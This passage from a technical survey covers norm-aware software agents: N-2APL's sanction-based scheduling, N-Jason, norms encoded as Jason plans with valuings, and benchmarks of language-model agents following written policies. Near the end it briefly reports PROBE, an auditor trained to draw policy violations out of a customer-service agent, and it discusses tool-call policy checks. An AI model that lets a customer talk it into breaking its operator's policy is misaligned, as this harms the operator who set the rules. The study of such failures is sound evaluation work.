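When a norm comes into force, the organisation sends the agent an event. For an obligation, the event specifies a state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction. For example, a reviewer might have to return a review by 5 pm on Friday or be put on the conference's blacklist. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal with that deadline. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the blacklist, since Alechina and colleagues don't assume the agent values the review itself.

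The agent stores a prohibition with the priority of its sanction, rather than as a goal, and compares the forbidden state with the listed effects of each plan. It drops a plan that would violate a prohibition more important than the plan's goal. If the goal is more important, the agent keeps the plan and accepts the sanction. The agent is sanctioned once for missing an obligation, but every time it violates a prohibition.

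In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues describe the first implementation and apply it to a location-based game. A truck carrying radioactive waste has two goals: to reach a certain square within two minutes and to drop part of its load within one minute. It loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. The programmer gives reaching the square the highest priority, followed by avoiding this loss and then dropping the load. The truck will therefore enter the forbidden area to reach the square, but not to drop its load. However, it can predict the violation only if the description of its move includes the squares along the way as well as the destination.

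### Which plans fit together

The programmer states how long each plan takes and marks as atomic any plan that the agent can't combine with other atomic plans. Reviewing a paper is atomic, but having lunch and taking a train are not, so the agent can eat a sandwich on the train while it reviews. A set of plans is feasible if it meets three conditions:

- Every plan finishes on time: next start + total duration − time already spent ≤ deadline.
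- No two atomic plans run at the same time.
- No atomic plan interrupts another that is already running.

To choose a feasible set, the agent goes through its plans in descending order of priority:

1. It drops the plan if the plan violates a prohibition that is more important than its goal.
2. If the plan is not atomic, the agent starts it now, provided it can finish on time.
3. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it into a queue in order of deadline. It keeps the plan only if every plan in the queue still finishes on time.

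The agent therefore selects plans for the queue by priority and orders them by deadline. If any order meets all the deadlines, putting the earliest deadline first does too. The computation grows with the square of the number of plans.

### The reviews and the family emergency

At 9:00, an agent has two reviews to write, one for AAMAS, a leading conference on multi-agent systems, and one for a workshop. It could write the workshop review by 12:00 and the AAMAS review by 16:00. Then it learns of a family emergency. All three tasks are atomic, and the hours here are invented:

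| Task | Time needed | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| family emergency | 3 hours | 13:00 | highest |
| AAMAS review | 4 hours | 17:00 | middle |
| workshop review | 3 hours | 15:00 | lowest |

The agent schedules the emergency from 9:00 to 12:00 and the AAMAS review from 12:00 to 16:00. The workshop review is due before the AAMAS review, so the agent would have to schedule it right after the emergency. The AAMAS review would then end at 19:00, two hours late, so the agent drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction. If it had followed deadlines alone, it would have written the workshop review and missed the more important AAMAS deadline. A "social" agent in BOID's sense, which ranks all obligations above its own goals, would write both reviews and ignore the emergency.

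The printed algorithm gets this example wrong. It moves the start of the AAMAS review to 15:00 to make room for the workshop review before checking whether everything fits. When it rejects the workshop review, it leaves the AAMAS review at 15:00. An implementation has to restore the old start times whenever it rejects a plan.

The ban on interruptions can also waste work. Suppose the AAMAS review is the agent's only task, and the emergency arrives at 10:00, an hour after the agent started the review. If the agent could pause the review, it could deal with the emergency until 13:00 and finish the review by 16:00. But N-2APL doesn't let it pause an atomic plan for another one, so it has to drop the review. It can start from scratch at 13:00 and finish at 17:00, with no time to spare.

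### Rational and perfectly rational agents

Alechina and colleagues call an agent norm-aware rational if it commits to a "preference-maximal" set of plans. Such a set is feasible, and at least one of the following is true of every plan left out:

- It could not meet its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit together with some of the chosen plans, all of equal or higher priority.
- It violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority.

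Taken literally, this definition lets the agent keep a plan that violates a more important prohibition, because it restricts only what the agent leaves out. The algorithm rules out such plans, as the researchers evidently intended.

A perfectly rational agent would also choose the best feasible set, meaning the one with the most high-priority plans or, if priorities are numbers, the highest total. Suppose an agent has eight hours for three equally important reviews, one of which takes eight hours and the others four each. If it considers the long review first, it keeps that one and drops the other two, which is preference-maximal but not optimal.

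N-2APL uses the weaker standard because finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If all the plans have the same deadline, choosing among them is the knapsack problem of filling a limited space with the most valuable items.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds when atomic plans only need to go into one queue. *Lawler-Moore Speedups via Additive Combinatorics* (2026) notes that if all the plans are equally important, the Moore-Hodgson algorithm quickly finds the largest set that the agent can finish on time. With a few strict priority levels, the agent can go through the plans in deadline order and record the shortest total time for each combination of how many plans it keeps at each level. For 20 plans on three levels, this takes about 9,000 steps at most. *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs* (2026) gives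 a more general result, which implies that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of different weights.

Scheduling is often manageable even when goals have numerical priorities. *Minimizing the Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs via (max,+)-Convolutions* (2022) describes an exact algorithm by Lawler and Moore from the late 1960s. Its running time grows with the number of jobs multiplied by the latest deadline. For 20 plans in a 40-hour week, measured in minutes, that is about 48,000 steps.

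### What N-2APL has to assume

Alechina and colleagues prove that their own algorithm is fast and always finds a preference-maximal set. They then show why it needs four restrictions:

| Restriction | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions have no deadlines | A plan may have to wait until a ban ends, so it has an earliest start time as well as a deadline |
| A plan is atomic as a whole or not at all | An atomic part has to wait for the steps before it |
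| Atomic plans can overlap with non-atomic ones | The agent has to work out how to group the non-atomic plans |
| Actions in different plans can run at the same time | A plan's duration depends on what else the agent is doing |

A norm-aware rational agent can't have a fast scheduling method without the restriction on prohibitions. If any one of the other restrictions is removed, the agent either isn't norm-aware rational or has no fast method. For instance, an agent that doesn't know how long each part of a plan takes may commit to plans that it later has to abandon, but having this information makes the scheduling problem hard.

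Three of the four cases lead to a strongly NP-complete problem, which means it stays hard even when all the durations and deadlines are small numbers. The shortcut of counting in minutes therefore doesn't help. These are worst-case results, though, and an agent with eight tasks to do one at a time could try all 40,320 orders.

An N-2APL agent has to treat every prohibition as permanent, so it may drop a plan that would be lawful an hour later. This restriction excludes some useful norms, such as those in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) that prohibit starting one action within a set time after another.

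N-2APL also assumes that each plan takes a fixed time that the agent knows in advance. *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) had already relaxed this assumption in a language called AgentSpeak(RT). The programmer sets a confidence level, such as 90%, and the agent allows enough time for each plan to succeed with that probability.

More caution can lead to more violations. Suppose the AAMAS review usually takes four hours, but the agent must allow five and a half to be 90% sure of finishing. The workshop review needs three and a half. After the emergency, neither fits before its deadline, so the agent drops both and incurs both sanctions, although it would probably have finished the AAMAS review on time. As a direction for future research, Agiollo and Omicini suggest that machine learning could help agents predict when a goal will become unreachable.

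N-2APL treats deadlines as absolute. Once the agent can no longer finish on time, it will incur the sanction anyway, so it stops working on the obligation. But most conference organisers would prefer a review an hour late to none at all. A designer could represent this preference with a smaller sanction for lateness and a larger one for never delivering, each attached to an obligation with its own deadline.

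### When one duty outweighs all the others

N-2APL assumes that avoiding one serious sanction is always better than avoiding any number of lesser ones. This is right for the family emergency, which should outweigh any number of reviews. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives another good example, a vehicle that should put avoiding collisions above using its turn signals correctly.

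This approach works badly when the sanctions are close in importance. Suppose the agent has four hours left and could write either the AAMAS review or four workshop reviews that take an hour each. If it ranks the AAMAS blacklist even slightly above a workshop's, it writes the AAMAS review and goes on four blacklists. It would make the same choice if the alternative were 24 ten-minute duties. Prohibitions raise the same problem, because a plan may violate any number of them as long as each is less important than the plan's goal.

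Giving the AAMAS and workshop reviews equal priority doesn't reliably help, because the algorithm may still consider the AAMAS review first and keep it. Combining equal priorities with a search for the best set would help. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) does something similar by giving each rule a weight as well as a priority. The agent trades off rules of the same priority by weight, but never breaks a more important rule to satisfy less important ones. Someone still has to decide which sanctions should have the same priority.

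Alechina and colleagues defend strict priorities partly because scheduling with numerical penalties is intractable, but Lawler and Moore's algorithm weakens that argument for a single queue of tasks. Their other reason is more convincing. An agent may know that being blacklisted by AAMAS is worse than being blacklisted by a workshop without knowing whether it is worse than being blacklisted by two workshops, and numerical penalties would require it to decide.

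The rulebooks for vehicles can also leave two rules unranked. However, *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that this can produce several solutions with no ranking between them, so the agent needs another way to choose.

### A norm for which the agent has no ready plan

An N-2APL agent adopts an obligation as a goal, but the programmer still has to provide plans for that goal. In *N-Jason*, Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) look for ways to reuse plans that the programmer wrote for other purposes. Their system extends Jason with deadlines, priorities and durations, using a scheduler based on AgentSpeak(RT).

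In their example, a robot serves beer in a pub. At some point it receives the message `obl(at(0,0), 115, 100)`, which means that because of a fire alarm, it must be at the exit, (0, 0), by time 115, with priority 100. No plan in its library responds to fire alarms or to this obligation, but it has a plan for moving to any position. The agent finds the plan as follows:

1. It searches for a plan triggered by the obligation itself and finds none.
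2. It extracts the required action and turns it into an ordinary goal, `+!at(0,0)`. The plan for moving matches this goal, so the agent adds the obligation to its events. Lee and colleagues call this event reconsideration.
3. When it processes the event, it again finds no plan for the obligation, so it repeats the search with the ordinary goal. This time it also tests context conditions and selects an applicable plan. This is option reconsideration.
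4. It schedules the plan with the obligation's deadline and priority.

The agent stores the obligation separately from its own goals because it might already want to go to the same place for another reason. In that case, it has two intentions with the same plan but different deadlines and priorities.

The robot leaves for the exit before making its remaining deliveries, as it should. But suppose the alarm comes at time 105, when one order needs 5 more units of time and another needs 10, both due by 130. Moving to the exit takes 5 units, so the robot arrives at 110. The obligation only required it to reach the exit, not to stay there, and it can still finish both orders by 130, so it goes back into the building to serve beer.

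Lee and colleagues also have the robot drop an earlier order as infeasible, although by their own figures it had time for all three orders. The robot starts at time 100, each order takes 10 units of time, and the deadlines are 115, 130 and 130.

N-2APL lets the agent's programmer rank the sanctions, whereas an N-Jason agent takes each norm's priority from the message. An organisation could therefore override almost all of an N-Jason agent's own goals by attaching a priority of 1,000 to every norm. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the compliance strategy is built into the language, so programmers can't write their own rules for deliberate violations. This design does let existing agents respond to norms without being reprogrammed.

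Like ν-BDI, N-Jason matches norms to plans by name, so the robot would ignore an alarm message containing `leave(pub)`. It checks prohibitions against events rather than effects, so a ban on `at(2,3)` would block the plan for moving there but not a beer delivery to the same table. Lee and colleagues implemented the system but left its performance evaluation for future work.

A scheduler can solve part of the commuter's ticket problem. If the agent must buy a ticket by 8:10, when the train leaves, and be at work by 9:00, N-Jason schedules buying the ticket first. This works if the agent can buy the ticket online. If it can buy one only at the station, it must do so partway through its commuting plan, after reaching the station and before boarding. N-Jason orders whole plans by deadline, so it would try to buy the ticket before leaving home. Winikoff and colleagues classify both N-2APL and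 N-Jason as unable to add such steps to a plan, and neither runs on an unmodified BDI platform.

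## Writing norms as ordinary goals and plans

Winikoff and colleagues write the norm as a goal with its own plans, in the same language as the rest of the agent, so that the agent can buy its ticket partway through the commute. An unmodified BDI platform can run the program.

The method has four steps:

1. Turn each norm into a small goal-plan tree.
2. Link the agent's own plans to that tree wherever the norm matters.
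3. Describe the consequences of each option.
4. Let the agent choose among its options at run time, using preferences over those consequences.

### Three ways to respond to a norm

At the top of each tree is the goal of dealing with the norm. Below it are three plans, whose contents depend on whether the norm is a "must" or a "must not":

| Plan | Context condition | "Must" do something | "Must not" do something |
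|---|---|---|---|
| violate | the norm addresses this agent | do nothing | do it |
| conform | the norm addresses this agent | do it | do nothing |
| not applicable | the norm doesn't address this agent | do nothing | do it |

Of the ADICO components, the attributes become the context conditions, the deontic determines the column, and the aim becomes the action. The designer uses the condition to place the links and the "or else" to describe the consequences of a violation.

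In Jason, the plans for violating the ticket rule and for conforming to it look like this:

`+!norm1 : passenger & best(upt,p5) <- true.`

`+!norm1 : passenger & best(upt,p6) <- !buy_ticket.`

Here `norm1` is the goal of dealing with the ticket rule, `p5` and `p6` label the two plans, and `true` is a plan body that does nothing. The `best` test lets the agent use a plan only if it prefers no other plan.

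A drawback of the "must not" pattern is that a conforming agent skips the forbidden action and carries on with its plan, even if later steps depend on that action. Skipping a step is harmless if a passenger was going to phone a friend from the train. But in the flood plan, an agent that skipped the banned evacuation into area 2 would isolate area 1, evacuate nobody, and then try to send in emergency services. A designer could instead make the conforming plan fail, so that the agent looks for another way to achieve its goal.

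### Linking the norm to the commute

For a "must", the designer looks for the point in the agent's plans where the norm applies and the agent can still take the extra step. For a "must not", the designer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action with the norm's goal. In Jason, one line links the commute to the ticket rule:

`^!do(goto(station))[state(pending)] <- .suspend(goToWork); !norm1; .resume(goToWork).`

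The symbol `^!` marks a meta-event, an event about the agent's own goals. When the agent is about to go to the station, it suspends the commute, deals with the ticket rule and then resumes it. According to Jason's *Class suspend*, a page of the language's documentation, suspending a goal stops every intention that pursues it until the agent resumes the goal. The agent therefore can't board before it deals with the ticket. In Normative AgentSpeak(L) it could, because commuting and buying the ticket were separate intentions.

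This link suits tickets that passengers can buy online. If they can buy tickets only at the station, the designer links from boarding the train instead, so the agent buys its ticket after it arrives and before it boards. A late link also lets the agent reconsider. If it planned to ride without a ticket but sees an inspector on the platform, it can raise its estimate of the fine and buy a ticket.

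The link has to use the right name for the step. In Winikoff and colleagues' commuting plan, the step is `!goto(station)`, but the link waits for `do(goto(station))`, so the two lines as printed would not connect. A designer can avoid this by writing `!norm1` directly into the commuting plan, just before the step. This also works in other BDI languages, but it means editing the original plan.

The programmer also needs to write a plan for when the goal `norm1` fails, for example because the ticket machine is broken. Without one, the agent never reaches the command that resumes the commute, and it stays at the station.

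The linking step covers only duties triggered by what the agent itself sets out to do. For example, the agent must pay a fine if an inspector catches it, but getting caught isn't part of its commuting plan. In Jason, the designer could write a separate plan that gives the agent the goal of dealing with that duty when it learns of the fine.

The designer must also take care with plans the agent uses in several places. Suppose the agent makes all its phone calls with one plan. If the designer replaced the call in that plan with a link to the ban on phoning from trains, the ban would also apply at home unless the designer added "on a train" to the context conditions.

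### Consequences and preferences

Winikoff and colleagues describe each option with "valuings", a term they take from Malle's *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004). A valuing is a property that counts for or against an option, such as being fast or expensive. The commuter's options have these:

| Option | Speed | Cost | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | slow | 0 | sustainable |
| ride-share | fast | 3 | |
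| drive | fast | 2 | |
| take the train | medium | depends on the ticket | sustainable |
| on the train: buy a ticket | | 1 | serves the public good |
| on the train: ride without one | | 1.5 | loss of reputation |

The 1.5 is the expected fine, which could come from a fine of 30 times the fare and a 5% chance of meeting an inspector.

The agent compares options by two rules:

- It prefers the faster option. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it really is.
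- Between options of equal speed, it prefers the cheaper one. It first multiplies any spending on the public good, such as a ticket, by a factor. The factor is below 1 if the agent values such spending and at least 1 if it doesn't.

The agent adds the consequences of the ticket rule to those of taking the train before comparing the train with other ways to get to work. Winikoff and colleagues call this valuing propagation. Without it, the agent would treat the train as free and discover the cost only on reaching the link.

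The researchers chose valuings over a single utility because people don't just compare the price of a ticket with the expected fine. People also like to feel that they are good citizens, and they worry about the embarrassment of getting caught. But neither of the two rules covers reputation, so embarrassment doesn't affect this agent. The example is therefore closer to a price comparison than the researchers intended, though a designer could add a rule about reputation.

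*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a care robot that chooses meals entirely by calculation. The robot estimates how far each option would leave its user below target on four values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability. It then squares the four shortfalls, weights them and adds them up.

Cranefield and colleagues report that the robot chooses pizza from a local shop over a frozen meal, but by their printed formula it should choose the frozen meal. The user's desire is already above its target, and the frozen meal does better on the other three values. A mistake like this can be hard to see in a single total, whereas separate rules about speed and cost are easier to check by eye.

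### How the agent picks a plan

One rule defines a plan as `best` for a goal if the plan's context condition holds and the agent prefers no other plan whose context condition also holds. To make this rule work, the designer adds beliefs that list each plan's label, goal, context condition and valuings.

The preferences don't have to rank every pair of options. If the agent has no preference between two plans, both can be best, and the platform picks one as usual. But the preferences must not form a cycle. If the agent preferred driving to the train, the train to ride-sharing, and ride-sharing to driving, none of the three would be best, so the agent would do none of them.

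Putting `best` in the context conditions weakens a BDI agent's ability to try another plan when one fails, which is one of the strengths of such agents. Suppose the car won't start, but the agent still believes it has a car. Driving remains the best plan, so ride-sharing still fails its `best` test, and the agent has no other plan to try. It can move on to the second-best plan only if the failure changes its beliefs about its options.

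The rule also attaches valuings to a whole plan, so the flood plan's ten bindings would all share one description, although only some send people into an unsafe area. ν-BDI can distinguish them because it simulates each binding separately.

### The price of a ticket

Suppose the agent values sustainability. The train, driving and ride-sharing then count as equally fast, so cost decides. Once the agent has chosen the train, it compares the ticket, at 1 times its factor for public spending, with an expected fine of 1.5:

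| Factor | Ticket counts as | Expected fine | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | buys a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | buys a ticket |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | has no preference |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | rides without a ticket |

The agent therefore switches from buying a ticket to riding without one when the factor passes 1.5. At exactly 1.5, Jason would by default use the plan that comes first in the program, which is to ride without a ticket. An agent that is neutral about public spending, with a factor of 1, still buys a ticket, but it would stop if it expected a fine of less than 1.

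Winikoff and colleagues report what the agent does in six situations. In all of them, work is too far away to walk, and the agent has a car only where the table mentions one:

| Situation | Factor | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| has a car | irrelevant | drives |
| has no car | irrelevant | uses a ride-share |
| values sustainability, doesn't need a ticket | irrelevant | takes the train |
| values sustainability | 0.5 | takes the train and buys a ticket |
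| values sustainability | 2 | takes the train without a ticket |
| values sustainability, has a car, driving costs less than usual | 1 | drives |

The last row is the case where the norm changes how the agent travels. An agent that didn't know the rule would consider the train free and choose it over driving. An agent that knows the rule counts the ticket as 1, so it drives if driving costs less than that. The researchers had to lower the cost of driving to get this result. At the usual cost of 2, the agent would always choose the train, which never costs more than the expected fine of 1.5.

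The norm makes no difference in the first two rows. An agent that doesn't value sustainability puts speed first, and it can always get a ride-share, which is faster than the train. It will pay 3 for the ride-share whatever the fine for riding without a ticket.

The same rules imply that the agent never walks. Ride-sharing counts as faster than walking even if the office is across the street, because the valuings for speed ignore distance. A designer could easily correct this, but would notice it only by working through the cases.

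### What the researchers tested

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the commuting scenario in Jason and published the code. They then made four changes to see how much of the program they would have to rewrite:

- To exempt small children and, outside peak hours, older people, they changed only the definition of "passenger".
- To add concession tickets, they wrote a second norm, extended the link and excluded concession travellers from the first norm.
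- To allow for different ways of buying tickets, they moved the link.
- To handle a failed commute, they added working from home as an alternative to going to work.

The last change has its own norms. The agent may work from home at most three days a week, and it should attend certain meetings in person. It prefers working from home unless that would break one of these norms. If it sets out for the office and the trip fails, it may be running late for a meeting. Running late changes its preferences because being on time matters more to it than attending in person. It then falls back on working from home, even though this breaks the second norm.

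The norm for concession tickets needs four plans, because passengers can break it in two ways: by travelling without a ticket, or by buying a concession ticket without carrying the card that proves they are entitled to it. The basic tree has no lawful option for a student who has left the card at home, though a designer could add the option of buying a full-price ticket. A norm's tree is itself a small plan library that somebody writes in advance, so it can have gaps too.

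These changes are some evidence that the program is easy to modify. But the researchers chose and made the changes themselves, so it is unclear how easily other programmers could modify it. They also claim that new norms don't require changes to the rest of the code. That is roughly true once the designer has prepared the agent, but this preparation includes adding a `best` test to the original plans.

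Winikoff and colleagues did not measure running time. To choose among *n* plans, the agent may have to make *n*(*n* − 1) comparisons, which is 12 for the four commuting plans and 90 for ten plans. That should be quick, though an agent with many links will repeat these comparisons often. For comparison, Cranefield and colleagues report that the optimiser in the care robot took 0.23 seconds to choose a meal.

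The researchers next want to build a larger system to measure this overhead and test more complex scenarios. They suggest a COVID-crisis social simulation that its developers currently have to redesign for each new norm.

### Comparison with earlier systems

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier work on whether an agent can add steps to comply with a norm, violate a norm on purpose, consider norms when selecting a plan, and run on an unmodified BDI platform.

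| System | Adds steps | Violates on purpose | Selects plans by norms | Unmodified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | no | no | only by suppressing plans | no |
| N-2APL | no | yes | no | no |
| N-Jason | no | yes | yes | no |
| NBDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| ν-BDI | no | yes | yes | no |
| JaCaMo | no | yes | no | no |
| Social commitments | no | no | yes | yes |
| Norms as plans (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

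Social commitments are promises that one agent makes to another. Programs that handle them usually don't record a sanction, so an agent can't weigh the consequences of breaking a promise.

Some entries depend on a narrow reading of the features. N-2APL and N-Jason turn an obligation into a goal, so their agents do perform extra actions to comply, but they can't insert those actions at a particular point in another plan. In Alechina and colleagues' *Programming norm-aware agents*, N-2APL also drops plans that would violate a sufficiently important prohibition, so norms do affect which plans it selects. The "no" for selecting plans is fair only if that feature means comparing several plans for the same goal.

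The entry for Normative AgentSpeak(L) in the last column is also debatable. Jason now has commands for listing, adding and removing plans at run time, so a programmer could probably reproduce most of the 2009 method without changing the platform.

Unlike N-2APL and N-Jason, the new method doesn't schedule obligations by deadline. It also can't predict whether a plan will lead to a forbidden state, which ν-BDI can do, so the designer has to forbid an action that leads to that state instead.

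### Which norms the designer still has to foresee

The method works well for a large number of independent norms. Twenty norms require 20 trees, or 60 short plans, plus the links and valuings. Norms that interact require more thought to write.

Suppose one norm forbids phone calls on the train and another requires anyone running late to phone the office. The plan for conforming to the second norm includes a call, so the designer has to link that call to the phone ban. If the agent obeys the ban, it skips the call, but the plan still succeeds and the program treats the duty to phone as done. To prevent this, the designer has to notice that the two norms can clash.

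A norm that the agent first encounters at run time is even harder to handle, and Winikoff and colleagues leave it for future work. Jason can already add plans to a running agent, so the difficulty is working out what to add.

The tree is the easiest part, because a program could fill in the pattern from a norm's ADICO components. The agent could also add the meta-event link without editing the commuting plan. But whoever places the link has to know that passengers buy tickets at the station. Somebody also has to estimate the ticket price and the fine, and make sure that the agent's preferences cover any new kind of consequence. If the sanction for breaking a new norm were a ban from the railway, the commuter's two rules would not cover it.

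N-Jason needs less preparation because it looks for an existing plan that fits the new norm. However, *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) warns that the agent's behaviour may surprise its programmer.

Hübner, Yan and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Thinking in Normative Contexts*, go further with a 2026 system that also runs in Jason. Before committing to a goal, their agent simulates a copy of itself in a model of its environment and checks for violations. This lets it handle forbidden states and norms that its plans don't mention. In one test, a ban on entering a traffic zone began after ten steps. The agent cut through part of the zone before the ban started and went around the rest.

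This agent needs accurate models of its environment and of the norms, and it never breaks a norm on purpose. It chooses only among plans it already has, and drops the goal if none of them complies with the norms. A commuter agent of this kind could account for a ticket rule that was new to it, but none of its plans includes buying a ticket, so it would take a ride-share instead of the train.

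## Norms for agents that plan with language models

When a commuter agent without a ticket-buying plan learns of the ticket rule, it takes a ride-share. A language model given the goal, the rule and a tool for buying tickets could instead write a new plan to go to the station, buy a ticket and board the train. It can also work out that a ban on `evacuate` covers a step called `relocate`, which a program that matches names would miss.

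Planning with a language model removes much of the work of writing plans, but the agent still has to learn that a rule exists, notice when it applies, resolve any conflict with other rules, and carry out what it requires. Many tests of these abilities used models that are now well behind the best, so their scores are better evidence of where the difficulties are than of how large they are today.

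### Noticing a norm that nobody mentions

Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot to pass a mug, and one mug is clean while two contain leftover coffee. The person probably wants the clean one, unless they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) uses requests like this to test whether 12 language models apply unstated norms. Its 9,000 scenes, generated from 51 originals, cover seven norms and two conflicts, such as whether to clear up a hazard or a dirty item first.

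GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 models, chose the expected object in 57% of scenes from the description alone. It reached 60% when it also received the scene in formal logic, and 99.6% when the researchers added a list of the norms. With the list, the average across all the models rose from about 44% to 71%.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models know little about implicit norms, but their human data cast doubt on this. They tried the original questions on 210 people and kept only the questions where the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Across all answers to the remaining questions, people chose the expected object alone just 50% of the time and with other objects another 34% of the time. Because people could choose several objects, these figures aren't strictly comparable with the models' scores, but the 57% score may reflect ambiguous questions as much as ignorance.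 The list also seems to state which consideration takes priority in each conflict, so the near-perfect score doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can rank norms by itself.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested whether models can recognise norms in stories about everyday situations such as queueing and littering. Five models answered eight questions about each of 30 short texts and 30 comic strips, covering what the norm was, whom it applied to, whether anyone broke it, and how others reacted. They got 95% right on the texts and 84% on the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%.

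The result for comics is less impressive than it sounds. Six of the eight questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that always answered "no" would score 69% on them.

The models were least accurate on stories in which somebody punishes bystanders for failing to punish a violator. Their median accuracy was 75% on these stories, compared with 96% on ordinary violations. An agent needs this kind of reasoning to predict sanctions, because a sanction often depends on whether somebody else does their duty, as with the certifiers who must suspend non-compliant farmers.

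### Learning a group's norms from its reactions

An agent may have to follow norms that nobody tells it about. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can infer a group's norms from how the group treats it. A newcomer, running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, joins two established agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The established agents share their reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden rule, such as including a check mark or using an invented word in place of "therefore". If the newcomer breaks the rule, they reply only "No response." The 48 rules are arbitrary, so a model can't know them from its training.

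Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough for the newcomer to follow the group's rule, even with a Claude Sonnet model. The researchers added a module that rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. The most reliable version edited the message to resemble the group's messages, and the result followed the rule 61% of the time. Versions that first tried to work out the rule were less reliable. Averaged over all versions, messages followed the rules 69% of the time when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano.

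Some of these failures have more to do with counting than with interpreting norms. The modules inserted a required symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but satisfied rules about exact counts, such as using a word exactly twice, only 17% of the time.

In another test, the established agents had personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too, and the modules that followed the real norm best copied the most habits. A commuter agent that learned this way might buy a newspaper with its ticket because the passengers ahead of it did.

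Copying everything is sensible if copying has no downside and being excluded is harmful. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited replies to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The modules kept copying even though they had information about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, both rule-following and accuracy on the exam questions fell by more than half. Young children do better in comparable experiments, copying pointless actions less when doing so has a downside for them.

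With only two established agents, though, the newcomer had little chance to tell one agent's habit from a rule of the group. A larger group or a stronger model would make the test fairer.

### Drawing conclusions from a stated norm

An agent that knows a norm must also reason from it correctly. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 640 short inferences about obligations and permissions. GPT-4o got 84% right without examples and 97% with one worked example of each pattern. On 480 two-step arguments, such as inferring that Mia must submit assignments because all first-year students must, worked examples raised its accuracy from 78% to 92%.

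Most of the models did poorly at inferring a permission from an obligation. For example, GPT-4o answered that "You must take care of your health" does not imply "You can choose to take care of your health". The benchmark counts this as an error, but GPT-4o explained that "can choose to" suggests the matter is optional, which is how most people would read it.

A more serious weakness was in reasoning about rules that contradict common sense. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94% on obligations and permissions that fit common sense, but 72% on those that contradict it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". One model, Phi-4, did better on the rules that contradict common sense. An agent in an unfamiliar society will encounter rules that conflict with its assumptions, so it needs to reason about them as well as it does about familiar ones.

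### Finishing a task under a written policy

Companies give customer-service agents their rules as written policies, and a test called τ-bench imitates this. As *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools connected to the company's systems. It must satisfy the customer while following the policy. The test then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the successor, τ²-bench, mixes tasks where the agent must refuse with tasks where it must make the right change, so an agent that refuses everything fails. In its telecom tasks, only the customer can carry out some of the required steps.

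The usual measure is whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but it scores 90% on this measure. An operator can also find and fix its failures much more easily.

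τ-bench has several limits as a test of norms. Its policies are a few pages long, and all the tasks in a domain share one. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) therefore uses a long handbook and a separate work request, so that a rule may matter dozens of tool calls after the agent read it.

The simulated customers also don't try to cause violations. *PROBE* (2026) derived ten checkable policies from τ-bench's rules and trained an auditor to find violations by talking to the agent. The auditor found 13 violations per 50 conversations before training and 29 afterwards, although the agent had the policy in its prompt throughout. They involved only two of the ten policies before training and three afterwards. An agent that scores well with cooperative customers can therefore still violate policies when a customer tries to make it do so.

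τ-bench also leaves out the problem of ranking norms, because the policy always takes precedence over the customer's wishes. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* instead sets a written procedure against a remembered preference of the user, without designating either as correct. It can therefore measure which one a model favours, but not whether the model is right. Karli's dispute with her husband over their joint medical file raises the same difficulty. A better model can't settle it unless somebody has decided whose word counts.

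### Where to put the norms

Designers can build norms into such an agent in several ways:

| Design | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| norms in the prompt | everything the model reads | nothing by force |
| a check before each tool call | the call, its arguments and any context the designer supplies | a forbidden call, before it runs |
| a norm calculus beside the model | scores and norms that other components supply | requests, tool calls and replies |
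| reports and sanctions among agents | whatever other agents notice and report | later actions of an agent it removes |

Putting norms in the prompt is the easiest option and the only one of these that shapes the plan from the start, so it suits obligations. A model that reads the ticket rule before planning can place the purchase between reaching the station and boarding. The jump to 99.6% in Abrams and colleagues' test shows how much a clear list can help. But nothing forces the model to follow the list, and the agent that *PROBE* audited broke policies in its own prompt. A designer who needs more assurance has to add something outside the model.

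### Checking each tool call

Checking only for forbidden tools is as crude as suppressing whole plans. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that an agent can break a policy with a tool it is allowed to use, for instance by using it on the wrong person's record, and all the violations in its test set involve permitted tools. The check therefore has to cover the arguments of the call, the data it touches and the situation.

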